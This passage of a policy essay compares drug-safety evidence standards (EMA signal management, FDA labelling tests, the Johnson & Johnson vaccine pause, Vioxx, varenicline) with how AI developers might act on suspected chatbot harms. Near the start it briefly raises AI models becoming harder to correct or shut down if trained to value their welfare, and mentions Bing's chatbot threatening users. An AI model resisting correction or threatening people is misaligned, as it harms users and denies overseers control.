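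Anthropic took a similar step with little downside in October 2026, though in this case the model was the one that might be harmed. Business Standard, in *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, reports that the company banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models from 12 November. The ban covers only extreme cases, not ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake.

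If the ban has almost no downside, a very small probability is enough to justify it. Birch's method requires more than high uncertainty; it requires evidence that meets a set standard. Such evidence is harder to get from a language model than from a crab. Models learn from human writing, so they can produce convincing complaints of suffering whether or not they suffer. The likelihood ratio of such a complaint is probably close to 1.

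Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, denies that these steps carry little risk. He argues that AI systems are not conscious, and TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he called protecting model welfare "very dangerous". He says models will become very hard to control if developers tell them in training that their welfare matters. This is the objection that precautions carry risks, applied to a precaution that seemed to have almost none. If he is right, the steps add some chance of losing control of a powerful system, and perhaps no plausible probability of suffering would be high enough to justify them.

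Suleyman's objection applies better to what developers tell models in training than to a rule about how customers behave. The two overlap, since later models will probably be trained on text about the ban. But his prediction needs evidence as much as the claim of suffering does, and it is much easier to test. A developer could train otherwise identical models with and without statements about their welfare and compare how readily they accept correction or shutdown.

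### The dispute over evidence in AI policy

Governments face the same problem with whole classes of models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change faster than evidence about their risks emerges. Early rules may therefore be ineffective and hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose people to serious harm.

Many people in this debate would wait for harm to appear, or at least for good evidence of it. Casper and colleagues quote several of them. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado wants regulators to first understand how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue that estimates of the risk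 from artificial general intelligence mean little because there are no past data to calibrate them.

There is a good case for this view because regulators can learn from an observed harm how the injury happens, whereas a rule written for an imagined mechanism may protect nobody and still be in force ten years later. Casado's question is also the right one to ask about any suspected harm because it concerns the base rate.

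A clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986. Even if every launch had carried a 10% risk of disaster, nine safe flights in a row would have had a 39% chance of happening. Waiting for observed harm also means that somebody must suffer it before anyone acts, which may be tolerable when the harm is a chatbot's rudeness but not when it is a weapon that could kill thousands.

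Casper and colleagues add that the amount of evidence available depends on the rules. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in early 2023, and no rule required it to. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers they notice, because the documents can be used in court. Regulators who require strong evidence before they act may therefore never get it, because companies have reasons not to produce it.

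Their solution is to separate substantive rules, which govern what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. Process rules include requirements to register a model, assess its risks, monitor it after release and report incidents. They argue that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the process rule produces the missing evidence.

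This brings the two sides closer than their rhetoric suggests. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, is one of Casper and colleagues' main targets, but it demands a high standard of evidence specifically for "highly committal" policy. Both groups would ask for more evidence before a ban than before a reporting duty. They still disagree about how burdensome process rules are. Casper and colleagues call the downside of requiring some unnecessary registrations practically negligible, which is surely true of one form at one large company. But they list 15 objectives, and small burdens add up for a regulated company much as small restrictions add up in a chatbot. Their case is strongest for incident reports and monitoring, which can reveal a harm nobody thought to look for.

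### What precaution changes in practice

The precautionary principle changes nothing for a developer who has a usable probability estimate and a mitigation with few downsides. In the chatbot example, the prompt change is better than doing nothing once the probability reaches about 3%, and no official version of the principle calls for action at a much lower probability. When the probabilities are usable, the principle also doesn't make a mitigation with major downsides easier to justify, unless the developer adopts one of the strong versions and accepts its problems.

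The precautionary principle changes who has to find the evidence. A developer can apply the expected-loss formula to whatever estimate it has, even if it has avoided learning more. The European Commission allows an authority to make the producer do the research, but only in particular cases. A company could do the equivalent by letting a product team keep a suspect feature only if the team studies the suspected harm and reports by a fixed date. This requirement partly corrects for a developer's habit of undervaluing research when other people would suffer most of the harm.

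The precautionary principle also changes how long a mitigation lasts. The European Commission ties provisional measures to the progress of science, so a measure stays while the evidence remains inconclusive and the risk seems too high. Without the duty to keep researching, a provisional measure could easily become permanent. An automatic expiry date is better for small prompt changes, because they accumulate. But if the suspected harm is severe, the mitigation should stay until the study produces a result, because an expiry date would reward the developer for letting the study run late.

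The most useful addition may be the minimum standard of evidence in the Pfizer ruling. The expected-loss formula can't show when the evidence is too weak to use, so it helps to require more than conjecture before a costly step. Such a minimum will sometimes exclude a real danger that nobody has studied yet, which is a good reason to apply it only to costly mitigations and to let a hunch that falls short of it still start an investigation.

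## How do drug regulators match evidence to action?

Drug regulators need little evidence to start an investigation, more to require a warning, and still more to tell doctors that certain patients must never take a drug. They publish most of these standards, so an AI developer setting its own standards can see how these work and where they are vague.

### From a report to a recommendation

Doctors and patients in the European Union who suspect that a medicine has caused harm can tell a national regulator or the manufacturer, which sends a report to EudraVigilance, a shared database run by the European Medicines Agency (EMA). A report means only that somebody suspected the medicine. EMA received about 1.77 million reports in 2025, including follow-ups and many reports from outside Europe, according to its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance for the European Parliament* (2026).

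A signal has to meet a higher but still low standard. EMA's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) gives the legal definition of a signal as information that suggests a new and potentially causal link between a medicine and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and that is judged to be "of sufficient likelihood to justify verificatory action". Meeting this standard justifies checking the link but doesn't by itself justify restricting the medicine, and a link that is probably false can meet it.

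EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) describes what happens next:

1. Detection: EMA, national regulators and drug companies search reports, studies and the scientific literature for possible signals.
2. Validation: whoever found the signal checks that the evidence justifies further analysis. Cases count for more if the reaction began after the patient took the drug, stopped when the patient stopped taking it, and has no other obvious cause.
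3. Confirmation: a designated expert or national regulator decides within 30 days whether the EU's drug safety committee, known as PRAC, should take up the signal.
4. Prioritisation: PRAC decides how urgent the signal is. It considers how severe and reversible the reaction is, how many people take the drug, and what would happen to patients who stopped.
5. Assessment: PRAC examines all the available evidence on whether the drug causes the reaction.
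6. Recommendation: PRAC can call for no action, more data, a changed label or a formal review of whether the drug should stay on the market.

The company usually has two months to send any extra data, and PRAC then has 60 days to assess them. Including confirmation, the process can easily take five months, by which time an AI developer may have replaced the model it was worried about. But EMA allows protective measures at any stage of the process, and companies must report the most urgent problems within three working days of recognising them.

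Very few suspicions reach PRAC. In 2025 EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, while PRAC took up 60 confirmed signals, 33 validated by EMA and 27 by national regulators. By the end of the year, 26 of the 60 had led to a change in the product information, 12 to routine monitoring and one to a formal review, and PRAC was still working on the other 21. When PRAC acted, it nearly always changed the information for doctors and patients and left the drug on sale.

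EMA calls a signal "refuted" when the assessment can't establish a causal link "at that point in time". The term is misleading because a link may still exist, particularly if the reaction is rare. An AI developer that copies the process would do better to call such a signal "not established".

### The proportional reporting ratio

Regulators can't study every report closely, so they use statistics to choose which ones to examine. One of the simplest is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares how often an event appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all the others. Suppose the database contains these reports:

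| | Reports naming the event | Other reports | All reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The drug | *a* = 8 | *b* = 992 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 2,000 | *d* = 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

The ratio is

[*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = 0.8% / 0.2% = 4.

The event makes up four times as large a share of this drug's reports as it does of the others'.

A typical rule flags the drug for review if there are at least three reports of the event and the lower end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval is above 1. Another common rule requires a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which chance alone would seldom produce. In the example, the confidence interval runs from about 2 to 8, so the drug meets both rules. If the drug had only 125 reports and one of them named the event, the ratio would still be 4, but the interval would run from about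 0.6 to 28 and neither rule would flag it.

A ratio of 4 doesn't mean that the drug quadruples the risk. The calculation uses the number of reports and ignores how many people took the drug, which could be ten thousand or ten million. The ratio also depends on the drug's other side effects. If the drug also caused mild nausea and 1,000 patients reported it, the event would make up 8 of 2,000 reports instead of 8 of 1,000, and the ratio would fall to 2, even though the drug would be just as likely to cause the event.

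Publicity can also distort the figures. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) lists unfounded safety scares, rapid growth in a drug's use and duplicate reports among the reasons why reports about the drug may suddenly increase. General publicity about a drug affects the ratio less than the raw count because it tends to increase reports of every kind, but a news story about one side effect would still raise the ratio.

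According to EMA, the choice of cut-offs matters more than the choice of statistic. Lower cut-offs find more real side effects but also produce more false alarms. A study published in 2013 tested various cut-offs on EudraVigilance, using known side effects. Raising the minimum number of reports from three to five reduced false alarms by 25% but lost 12% of the true signals that the system would otherwise have detected early.

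Whether the higher cut-off is better depends on how serious each kind of error is. Suppose the lower cut-off produces 100 true signals and 400 false ones. The higher cut-off would then spare staff 100 investigations of false signals but delay the discovery of 12 real side effects, or about eight investigations avoided for each delay. That is probably worthwhile if the side effects are rashes, but probably not if they include liver failure.

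The same researchers found that requiring a higher ratio was a worse way to reduce false positives, because it missed too many real side effects. EMA therefore advises raising the minimum count instead. The ratio doesn't measure risk, but it tends to be higher when the risk is higher, so a strict cut-off would miss drugs that raise a risk only modestly.

Regulators give reports of some events special attention whatever the statistical ratio is. EMA's *Signal management* describes a list of these events, which are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. An AI developer could keep a similar list of model behaviours, such as encouraging a suicidal user to go ahead, and have someone read every suspected case.

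### Graded standards in US law

US law links particular kinds of evidence to particular steps. The standards for labels are in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), and FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011) explains how the agency applies them. The tests for the last three steps in this table come mainly from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

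| Step | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Listing an adverse reaction | "Some basis to believe" that the drug causes it |
| Warning | "Reasonable evidence of a causal association" with a significant hazard |
| Boxed warning | A hazard serious enough to need special prominence, ordinarily supported by clinical data |
| Contraindication (telling doctors not to use the drug in a given situation) | A known hazard, with a risk that clearly outweighs any possible benefit |
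| Restricted distribution | The drug is safe enough only if the FDA limits who can supply or use it |
| Immediate suspension | An "imminent hazard to the public health" |
| Withdrawal of approval | Evidence that the drug is unsafe, or that it is no longer "shown to be safe" |

Listings, warnings and contraindications need progressively better evidence that the drug is the cause. A company must add a warning as soon as it has reasonable evidence of a causal link, even if the link is not definitely established. For a contraindication based on reactions in patients, the FDA ordinarily expects the link to be "well established". This is what we would expect from the action threshold, because doctors can still prescribe a drug that carries a mistaken warning, whereas a mistaken contraindication takes the drug away from patients who would have benefited.

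The Code of Federal Regulations limits contraindications to "known hazards and not theoretical possibilities". A company can't list allergy as a contraindication, for example, merely because an allergic reaction is conceivable. But a hazard can count as known before it has injured anyone. FDA accepts a contraindication when the drug's chemistry makes a reaction highly likely, or when animal studies raise substantial concern, provided the risk outweighs any benefit. The EU court drew a similar distinction in the Pfizer case.

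Whether a drug gets a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, depends more on how bad the injury is than on how certain it is that the drug caused it. Serious toxicity in animals can be enough if there are no clinical data. This is consistent with the threshold formula, in which a worse harm justifies a given step at a lower probability.

When a drug works but has a risk so serious that the FDA would otherwise reject or withdraw it, the agency can restrict its distribution, for instance by letting only certified pharmacies dispense it. An AI developer could use the same test to decide whether to offer a risky feature only to approved customers.

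Regulators can sometimes withdraw a drug without conclusive proof that it causes harm. After offering the company a hearing, the FDA can withdraw approval if new evidence, combined with the old, means that the drug is no longer shown to be safe. Serious new doubts can be enough, because the company had to prove the drug's safety before selling it and must still be able to prove it. The FDA can suspend approval before a hearing only if there is an imminent hazard. In the EU, regulators can suspend or revoke an authorisation if they conclude that the medicine's benefits no longer outweigh its risks.

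### What counts as reasonable evidence

FDA names seven factors to consider in deciding whether there is reasonable evidence for a warning. Most have a rough equivalent for a chatbot.

| FDA factor | Possible equivalent for a chatbot |
| --- | --- |
| How often people report the event | Complaints per million users of a version |
| A higher rate than with a placebo or another drug in controlled trials | A higher rate than with another version in a randomised test |
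| More harm at higher doses | More harm among users whom researchers assign to heavier use |
| Consistency with the drug's pharmacology | Replays in which the model behaves in a way that could cause the injury |
| Timing | Injuries that begin after people start using the version |
| Improvement when the patient stops the drug, and relapse on restarting | Improvement after a rollback, and relapse if the version returns |
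| Related drugs that cause the same event | Similarly trained models that cause the same injury |

The FDA doesn't rank the factors or say how many a company needs, but some are stronger than others. A higher rate in a controlled trial is strong evidence of cause, while timing alone is weak, because some people will fall ill soon after starting any drug. It can be very persuasive if the problem returns when a patient restarts the drug, but doctors often can't ethically test this. An AI developer can replay saved conversations with the suspect version to see whether the behaviour returns, without exposing anyone to it.

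Evidence from related drugs can justify a warning about a reaction before anyone has reported it with the drug in question. Beasley and Tamura, in *What We Know and Do Not Know by Conventional Statistical Standards*, give the example of neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs. US labels warn of it for every antipsychotic that blocks dopamine, even if nobody has reported a case with that drug. Beasley and Tamura call the risk in such a case a supposition rather than an empirical finding. The supposition seems sensible, and a developer that finds a fault in one model has similar grounds for suspecting others it trained the same way.

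Beasley and Tamura complained in 2018 that, as far as they knew, no regulator had defined "reasonable evidence" in practical terms or given it a number. The term might mean a probability above 50%, as in a civil lawsuit, or something lower. A US appeals court described reasonable evidence in *In Re Fosamax (Alendronate Sodium) Products Liability Litigation* as a standard that a wide range of evidence could meet. The Supreme Court later set aside the judgment on another point.

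A single probability threshold wouldn't suit every warning, because a suspected fatal reaction justifies action on weaker evidence than a suspected mild headache does. But if the regulator gives no numbers, two reviewers can interpret its wording very differently without knowing it. The regulator could keep its flexible wording and publish the rough probability it had in mind in each case.

The rule for older drugs is looser still. *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling for human prescription drug*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), requires a company to warn when there is reasonable evidence of "an association" between the drug and a serious hazard. The word "causal" does not appear before "association", and under the next clause nobody needs to have proved a causal relationship. Read literally, the rule would be satisfied by a correlation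 that arose only because sicker people took the drug.

Another dispute is about when companies may add warnings voluntarily. Under an FDA (2008) rule, a company can strengthen a drug's warnings before the agency has reviewed the change, but only if it has new information and reasonable evidence of a causal association. The same standard of evidence makes a warning compulsory. The consumer group Public Citizen objected, in its *Letter on the Ability of Drug Companies to Add Safety Warnings*, that companies would use the causal standard to delay warnings. It also argued that the standard for allowing a warning needn't be the same as the standard for requiring one.

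Public Citizen is right that these are separate questions. Under a single standard, a company whose evidence falls just short can't warn doctors through the label until the FDA agrees, even if it wants to. The best counterargument is that too many warnings make the important ones easier to miss, which is why the FDA advises using bold text sparingly. The FDA also doesn't have to rely on companies to come forward, because a 2007 law lets it require label changes when it learns of new safety information, as McCrohan notes in *A Dynamic Future in Sight for Drug Labeling*.

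### How far the comparison with AI models holds

An AI developer could adopt this graded structure with few changes. It could record a possible harm in a model's documentation when there is some basis to believe in it, warn users when there is reasonable evidence, and block a use when the hazard is known and outweighs any benefit. Unlike a drug regulator, a developer can also quickly alter a product that people already have, for example by changing a system prompt within hours and changing it back the next day. Drug law therefore gives little guidance on the mildest mitigations, which are the ones developers use most often.

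The reader of a prescription drug's label is usually a doctor, who can weigh the risk for a particular patient. Chatbot users have to interpret a warning by themselves, and the ones in most danger may be the least able to. So when the evidence would justify a warning for a drug, an AI developer may need to change the model's behaviour instead.

The statistics carry over less well, because chatbots change every few weeks, while a medicine's composition and dose stay the same for years as reports accumulate. Suppose a developer pools the reports on ten versions, each with 1,000 reports. The event appears in two reports for each of the nine older versions, which matches the background rate of 0.2%, but in eight for the newest. The ratio is 4 for the newest version alone but only 1.3 in the pooled data, where the lower end of the confidence interval is below 1, so the pooled data would not trigger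 an alert. Every report therefore needs to record the exact version and system prompt. Even then, minutes of use are a poor measure of dose, because an hour spent discussing a delusion is a very different exposure from an hour spent fixing a spreadsheet.

Medicines also reach the market with more evidence behind them than chatbots do. EU regulators authorise a medicine only if data show that its benefits outweigh its risks, according to EMA. Trials usually reveal the common side effects, so later monitoring is mostly for rare or delayed ones. Chatbot developers test what their models write and whether users like it, but before launch they rarely test how months of use affect people. An unnoticed common harm is therefore more plausible for a new chatbot than for a new drug, so the developer should start from a higher probability of harm.

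The missing trials also make it harder to judge whether a mitigation would sacrifice too much benefit. When regulators consider withdrawing a drug, they have measurements of how much it helps. A chatbot's developer may know how many people use it and how much they like it, but not how much it helps them.

Reports about drugs come from many people outside the manufacturer, though only about 6% of those that EudraVigilance received in 2025 came directly from patients and consumers. A doctor's report can include test results and a judgement about other possible causes. EMA also publishes the number of reports for each medicine, so outsiders can look for patterns. Chatbot complaints mostly go to the developer, often with no medical information, and proposals for public reporting of AI incidents are still far from matching the drug system.

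A developer working alone also has nothing suitable to compare its reports with. The proportional reporting ratio works because the database covers thousands of substances from different companies. If one developer compared its models only with each other, a harm that all of them caused equally would give a ratio of 1 and go unnoticed. Developers would need to pool their reports and use the same terms for the same injuries, as drug companies do.

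The last difference is that a medicine's manufacturer doesn't have the final say on its safety. Companies do much of the work, but regulators search the same database and can overrule them. In a pilot scheme that began in 2018, companies had to search EudraVigilance for signals involving a limited list of substances and notify regulators of what they found. By the end of 2025 they had sent 61 notifications, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. Regulators were already monitoring this data, so the figures don't show that companies are bad at finding problems in their own records. For most chatbots, nobody outside the company searches the conversations, so if the developer misses a signal or decides it is too weak, usually no one else is in a position to disagree.

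## How often have early drug warnings been right?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often drug warnings are right, because researchers never properly test most of them. Two attempts at counting come closest to providing one. Several well-documented cases show what regulators can lose by acting too late or by acting on a harm that isn't real.

### Following up the signals

In *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Venning (1982) revisited 52 first reports of suspected side effects, published in four leading medical journals in 1963, to check 18 years later which were correct. Five came from deliberate investigations of reactions that researchers had reason to look for, and all five were correct. The other 47 were essentially anecdotes, and about three quarters of them were also correct.

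That is a surprisingly good record for such weak evidence, but it overstates how reliable anecdotes are in general. The journals' editors had already chosen which reports to print, and 14 of the 47 involved reactions whose cause is unlikely to be mistaken, such as those that immediately follow a dose. A slow psychological change is much harder to attribute, so a chatbot developer shouldn't expect three quarters of the complaints it receives to be right about the cause.

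*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar et al., 2022) covers a more recent and much larger group, the 603 potential signals from side-effect reports that the FDA published between 2008 and 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them (about 69%). It took action on 322 of those (78%) and no action on the other 91. It changed the drug's label in 319 cases and issued a public communication in 59.

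The FDA can change a label when a link between a drug and a harm is only plausible, so a high rate of action doesn't show that the signals were right. Researchers therefore looked for independent support for 82 signals from 2014 and 2015. They found 1,712 relevant publications, but 70% were case reports or case series, which have no comparison group. *Study highlights lack of transparency in FDA's regulatory safety actions* (Schneider, 2022) reports that the researchers didn't count these as corroboration. To count, a study had to find a statistically significant link in the same direction as the FDA's action.

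The FDA had resolved 76 of the 82 signals, and relevant research existed for 57 of those. At least one study corroborated the agency's action for 17 of the 57, or 30%. Sentinel, the FDA's system for studying drug safety in insurance claims and health records, had public assessments for only four of the signals, and none of them corroborated the FDA's action.

Dhodapkar and colleagues suggest that the FDA either acts on evidence it doesn't publish or needs to evaluate signals more thoroughly. Both could be true. FDA staff can see the full details of each report, companies' trial data and the decisions of foreign regulators. But Joseph Ross, the paper's senior author, told Schneider that few of the safety actions had any documented evidence beyond case reports. HCPLive quotes the researchers' conclusion that the agency has "a low evidentiary threshold" for adding side effects to labels.

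The share of warnings that were right may be higher or lower than the 30% that were corroborated. A warning usually lacks corroboration because nobody has done an adequate study, and for a rare side effect an adequate study may be impossible. Suppose a drug doubles the risk of an illness that strikes one person in 100,000 each year. If researchers followed 100,000 users and 100,000 non-users for a year, they would expect two cases against one, and no analysis could distinguish that difference from chance. The FDA could be right about every drug of this kind without any of its warnings being corroborated. The 30% could also be too high, because one significant result counts as corroboration and some significant results are flukes.

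### The pause in Johnson & Johnson's vaccine

On 13 April 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses, and six recipients, all women aged 18 to 48, had developed a rare and severe type of blood clot. They fell ill 6 to 13 days after vaccination, with clots in the veins that drain the brain and low levels of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot.

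In their joint statement, the CDC and FDA (2021) said they wanted the pause so that experts could review the cases and doctors would know that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could be dangerous for these patients.

These six cases amounted to fewer than one per million doses, but they were far more informative than 50 mental health crises among hundreds of millions of chatbot users. The combination of symptoms was so unusual that almost nobody would have had it by coincidence. The cases also appeared at similar times after vaccination, within about a week of each other, and doctors in Europe had just described the same syndrome after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which works in a similar way.

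The committee of outside experts that advises the CDC on vaccines met on 14 and 23 April. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports 15 confirmed cases in about 8 million doses by the second meeting. Thirteen were in women aged 18 to 49, and three of the 15 patients had died. The committee compared the risk with what the vaccine would prevent over the following month.

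| Per million doses | Women aged 18–49 | Women aged 50 and over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covid-19 hospital admissions prevented | 297 | 2,454 |
| Intensive care admissions prevented | 56 | 661 |
| Covid-19 deaths prevented | 6 | 394 |
| Clotting cases expected | 7 | 1 |

The risks and benefits were closest for younger women. If a fifth of clotting cases continued to be fatal, seven cases would mean one or two deaths, while vaccination would prevent six deaths from Covid-19. Nationally, the committee estimated from its models that resuming vaccination of all adults would prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths in six months and cause about 26 clotting cases. The committee voted 10 to 4 to resume. The agencies lifted the pause the same day, ten days after it began, and added a new warning to the vaccine's fact sheets. The four members who voted no wanted stronger wording about the risk to younger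 women.

The signal turned out to be right. *CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization* (Farizo, Nair and Marks, 2022), an internal FDA memorandum, counts 54 confirmed cases and eight deaths among people given the Janssen vaccine by the end of August 2021, or about 3.8 cases per million doses. In December 2021 the FDA concluded that the evidence supported a causal link, and the CDC recommended the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines over Janssen's. In May 2022, when the count had reached 60 cases and nine deaths, the FDA restricted the vaccine to adults who couldn't get another Covid-19 vaccine or would refuse one. It revoked the authorisation in June 2023. According to the FDA's *Janssen COVID-19 Vaccine*, there was no demand for new supplies in the US by then.

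The rate of clotting cases per million doses was slightly lower in May 2022 than in December 2021, so the restriction wasn't a response to a growing danger. In April 2021 the committee had compared a month with the vaccine to a month without it, and the risk was worth taking because the alternative was no protection. A year later a different vaccine that didn't cause these clots was widely available, so most people no longer had good reason to take the risk.

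It is harder to judge whether the pause itself was worth it. The committee's projections imply that about 108,000 people a day had been getting this vaccine, so a ten-day pause postponed roughly 1.1 million doses. At the rates in the later data, those doses would have caused about four clotting cases and probably no more than one death. The larger benefit should have come from alerting doctors, but Farizo and colleagues note that the share of cases that were fatal did not fall after the pause, and that none of the patients who died had been on intravenous heparin.

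But the pause damaged public confidence. Willingness to take this vaccine fell from 49% before the pause to 19% by 19 April, according to MacNeil and colleagues. It is disputed whether people also turned against the other vaccines.

Most surveys suggest that the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccinations did not make Americans more hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) found that the hesitant share of unvaccinated Americans was rising by 0.7 percentage points per day before the pause, rose by 0.4 points per day during it, and then levelled off. Some rise was likely anyway, because the keenest people left the unvaccinated group as they got their doses. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) found no significant change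 in the hesitancy trend among all adults, though people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety. The COVID States Project's *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use* compared the same people's answers before and after the pause and found slightly less hesitancy.

*Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (Kohler, 2022), an undergraduate thesis, looks at vaccinations instead of attitudes and reaches the opposite conclusion. It estimates that the pause led to 11 million fewer vaccinated Americans by mid-June and as many as 500 extra deaths from Covid-19. The estimate depends on a model of how many people would have been vaccinated without the pause, at a time when demand was probably slowing anyway. PLOS Blogs' *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?* reviews 12 studies of this pause and the European pauses of AstraZeneca's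 vaccine, and finds little sign that the damage spread to other vaccines. One of the 12 studies compared nine European countries that paused AstraZeneca's vaccine with 19 that didn't, and found that vaccination fell by less than 1% after the pauses, which could easily be chance.

The surveys are more consistent with each other than with Kohler, but people can tell a pollster they still intend to get vaccinated and then keep putting it off. Even if Kohler's figure were ten times too high, the pause would have led to about 50 deaths, many more than it prevented by postponing doses.

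### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, is the standard example of acting too late. In the VIGOR trial, researchers randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to take rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. The results published in November 2000 included 17 heart attacks in the rofecoxib group and four in the naproxen group.

Merck suggested that rofecoxib was harmless and that naproxen had protected people's hearts. The trial had no placebo group, so nobody could rule this out. But to explain the result, naproxen would have had to prevent about three quarters of heart attacks, and even low-dose aspirin, which doctors prescribe for this purpose, prevents perhaps a third at most. The result was therefore much more probable if rofecoxib was causing at least some of the heart attacks.

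The FDA and Merck added the findings to the label's precautions in April 2002, and the drug stayed on sale. The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial designed to test whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the colon, which compared the drug with a placebo in 2,586 people. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred in 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on the placebo, a difference of about seven extra events a year for every 1,000 people taking the drug. By the time Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004, nearly four years after VIGOR appeared, around 80 million people had taken it.

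It is less clear that the FDA should have withdrawn the drug in 2000, because people taking rofecoxib in VIGOR had about half as many serious stomach problems. There is a much stronger case that somebody should have started a placebo-controlled trial designed to count heart attacks, and that doctors should have been prominently warned in the meantime against giving the drug to people with heart disease. Merck never ran such a trial. Its results would have been extremely valuable, because millions of people were taking the drug and other painkillers were available.

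### Warnings that the FDA later removed

Varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, had the opposite history. After reports of depression and suicidal behaviour among people taking it, the FDA required a boxed warning in July 2009. The reports were hard to interpret because smokers are more likely to be depressed and quitting can itself lower mood, so the FDA also required a large trial.

In that trial, called EAGLES, researchers randomly assigned 8,144 smokers to varenicline, the drug bupropion, nicotine patches or a placebo. Among people with no history of psychiatric illness, 1.3% of those on varenicline had a significant psychiatric problem, compared with 2.4% on the placebo. Among people with such a history, the figures were 6.5% and 4.9%, a difference that chance could explain. The results came out in 2016, and the FDA removed the boxed warning that December.

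The warning may also have kept some people from quitting smoking. In EAGLES, about 22% of the people on varenicline stayed off cigarettes from the ninth week to the twenty-fourth, compared with 16% on patches and 9% on the placebo. For every 1,000 smokers who used patches instead of varenicline because of the warning, about 60 fewer would have stopped smoking for that period, and for every 1,000 who took nothing instead, about 120 fewer. Nobody knows how many smokers made either choice. The FDA's decision in 2009 was still defensible, because the suspected harm included suicide and doctors could still prescribe the drug, but the warning lasted more than seven years.

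The FDA has since removed a warning that began with even less evidence. GLP-1 drugs such as Wegovy imitate a hormone that reduces appetite. Three that were approved for weight loss carried a warning about suicidal thoughts from the day they went on sale, because of reports about older, quite different weight-loss medicines. GLP-1 drugs approved for diabetes had no such warning.

In July 2023, the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking GLP-1 drugs. Its first review of the trials found no link, but there were too few cases to be confident. The agency then pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients. It also compared rates of self-harm among 2.2 million people with diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or another type of medicine. Neither analysis found an increased risk, and in January 2026 the FDA (2026) asked the manufacturers to remove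 the warning. Few drugs have this much data, so a similar warning on a less widely used medicine could stay in place indefinitely, whether or not it was correct.

A warning can also be right for some patients and misleading for others. In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove most of the boxed warnings from hormone treatments for menopause. Those warnings relied heavily on a trial of women who were 63 on average, but most women who start treatment are about ten years younger.

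### The antidepressant warning

In October 2004 the FDA required a boxed warning that antidepressants increase the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. The evidence was better than it is for most warnings. FDA staff had pooled 24 short randomised trials with more than 4,400 young patients and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those on antidepressants and 2% of those on a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide.

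Critics think the FDA's boxed warning on antidepressants frightened doctors and families away from treatment. Dawson and Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, cite a systematic review by Soumerai and colleagues, which found "significant unintended reductions in mental health care" after the FDA's warnings and marked increases in suicide deaths and in poisonings with psychiatric drugs. If the warning caused those deaths, it did far more harm than expected.

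The evidence that the warning caused harm is weaker than the evidence for the original risk. The critics mostly rely on population trends before and after 2004, but many other influences on young people's mental health also changed over that period. Spielmans and colleagues, who defended the warning in the 2020 paper *Duty to Warn*, also object that poisonings with psychiatric drugs are a poor measure of suicide attempts. Dawson and Pies themselves prefer studies that follow individual patients, because a correlation across a population may not hold for the individuals in it. By that standard, the case against the warning needs better support too.

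But the trials behind the warning don't settle the matter either. Dawson and Pies point out that most company trials exclude patients who are actively suicidal, and that researchers often combine passing suicidal thoughts with suicide attempts, although such thoughts are a poor predictor of attempts. The 4% and 2% are therefore weak evidence of how many deaths antidepressants prevent or cause.

Regulators have not accepted that such warnings do more harm than good. In October 2026 the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced that patient leaflets for antidepressants would get a new boxed warning directing readers to the information on suicidal thoughts. It said the aim was "not to discourage use", and it is preparing another leaflet, covering both benefits and risks, for patients to receive when they first discuss treatment. Finding out whether the warning discourages use anyway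 will require measuring how many patients start and stop treatment.

This dispute matters for any mitigation that is assumed to have little downside. In the chatbot example, a prompt change that had a downside of 1 unit and removed 30 units of harm was worth making at a probability of about 3%. Suppose the developer adds a warning that removes just as much harm but has a downside of 10 units because it drives away people whom the chatbot was helping. The threshold is then 33%. A developer that assumed a downside of 1 unit would act on many suspicions that it should only have investigated.

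### Why famous cases can't give an error rate

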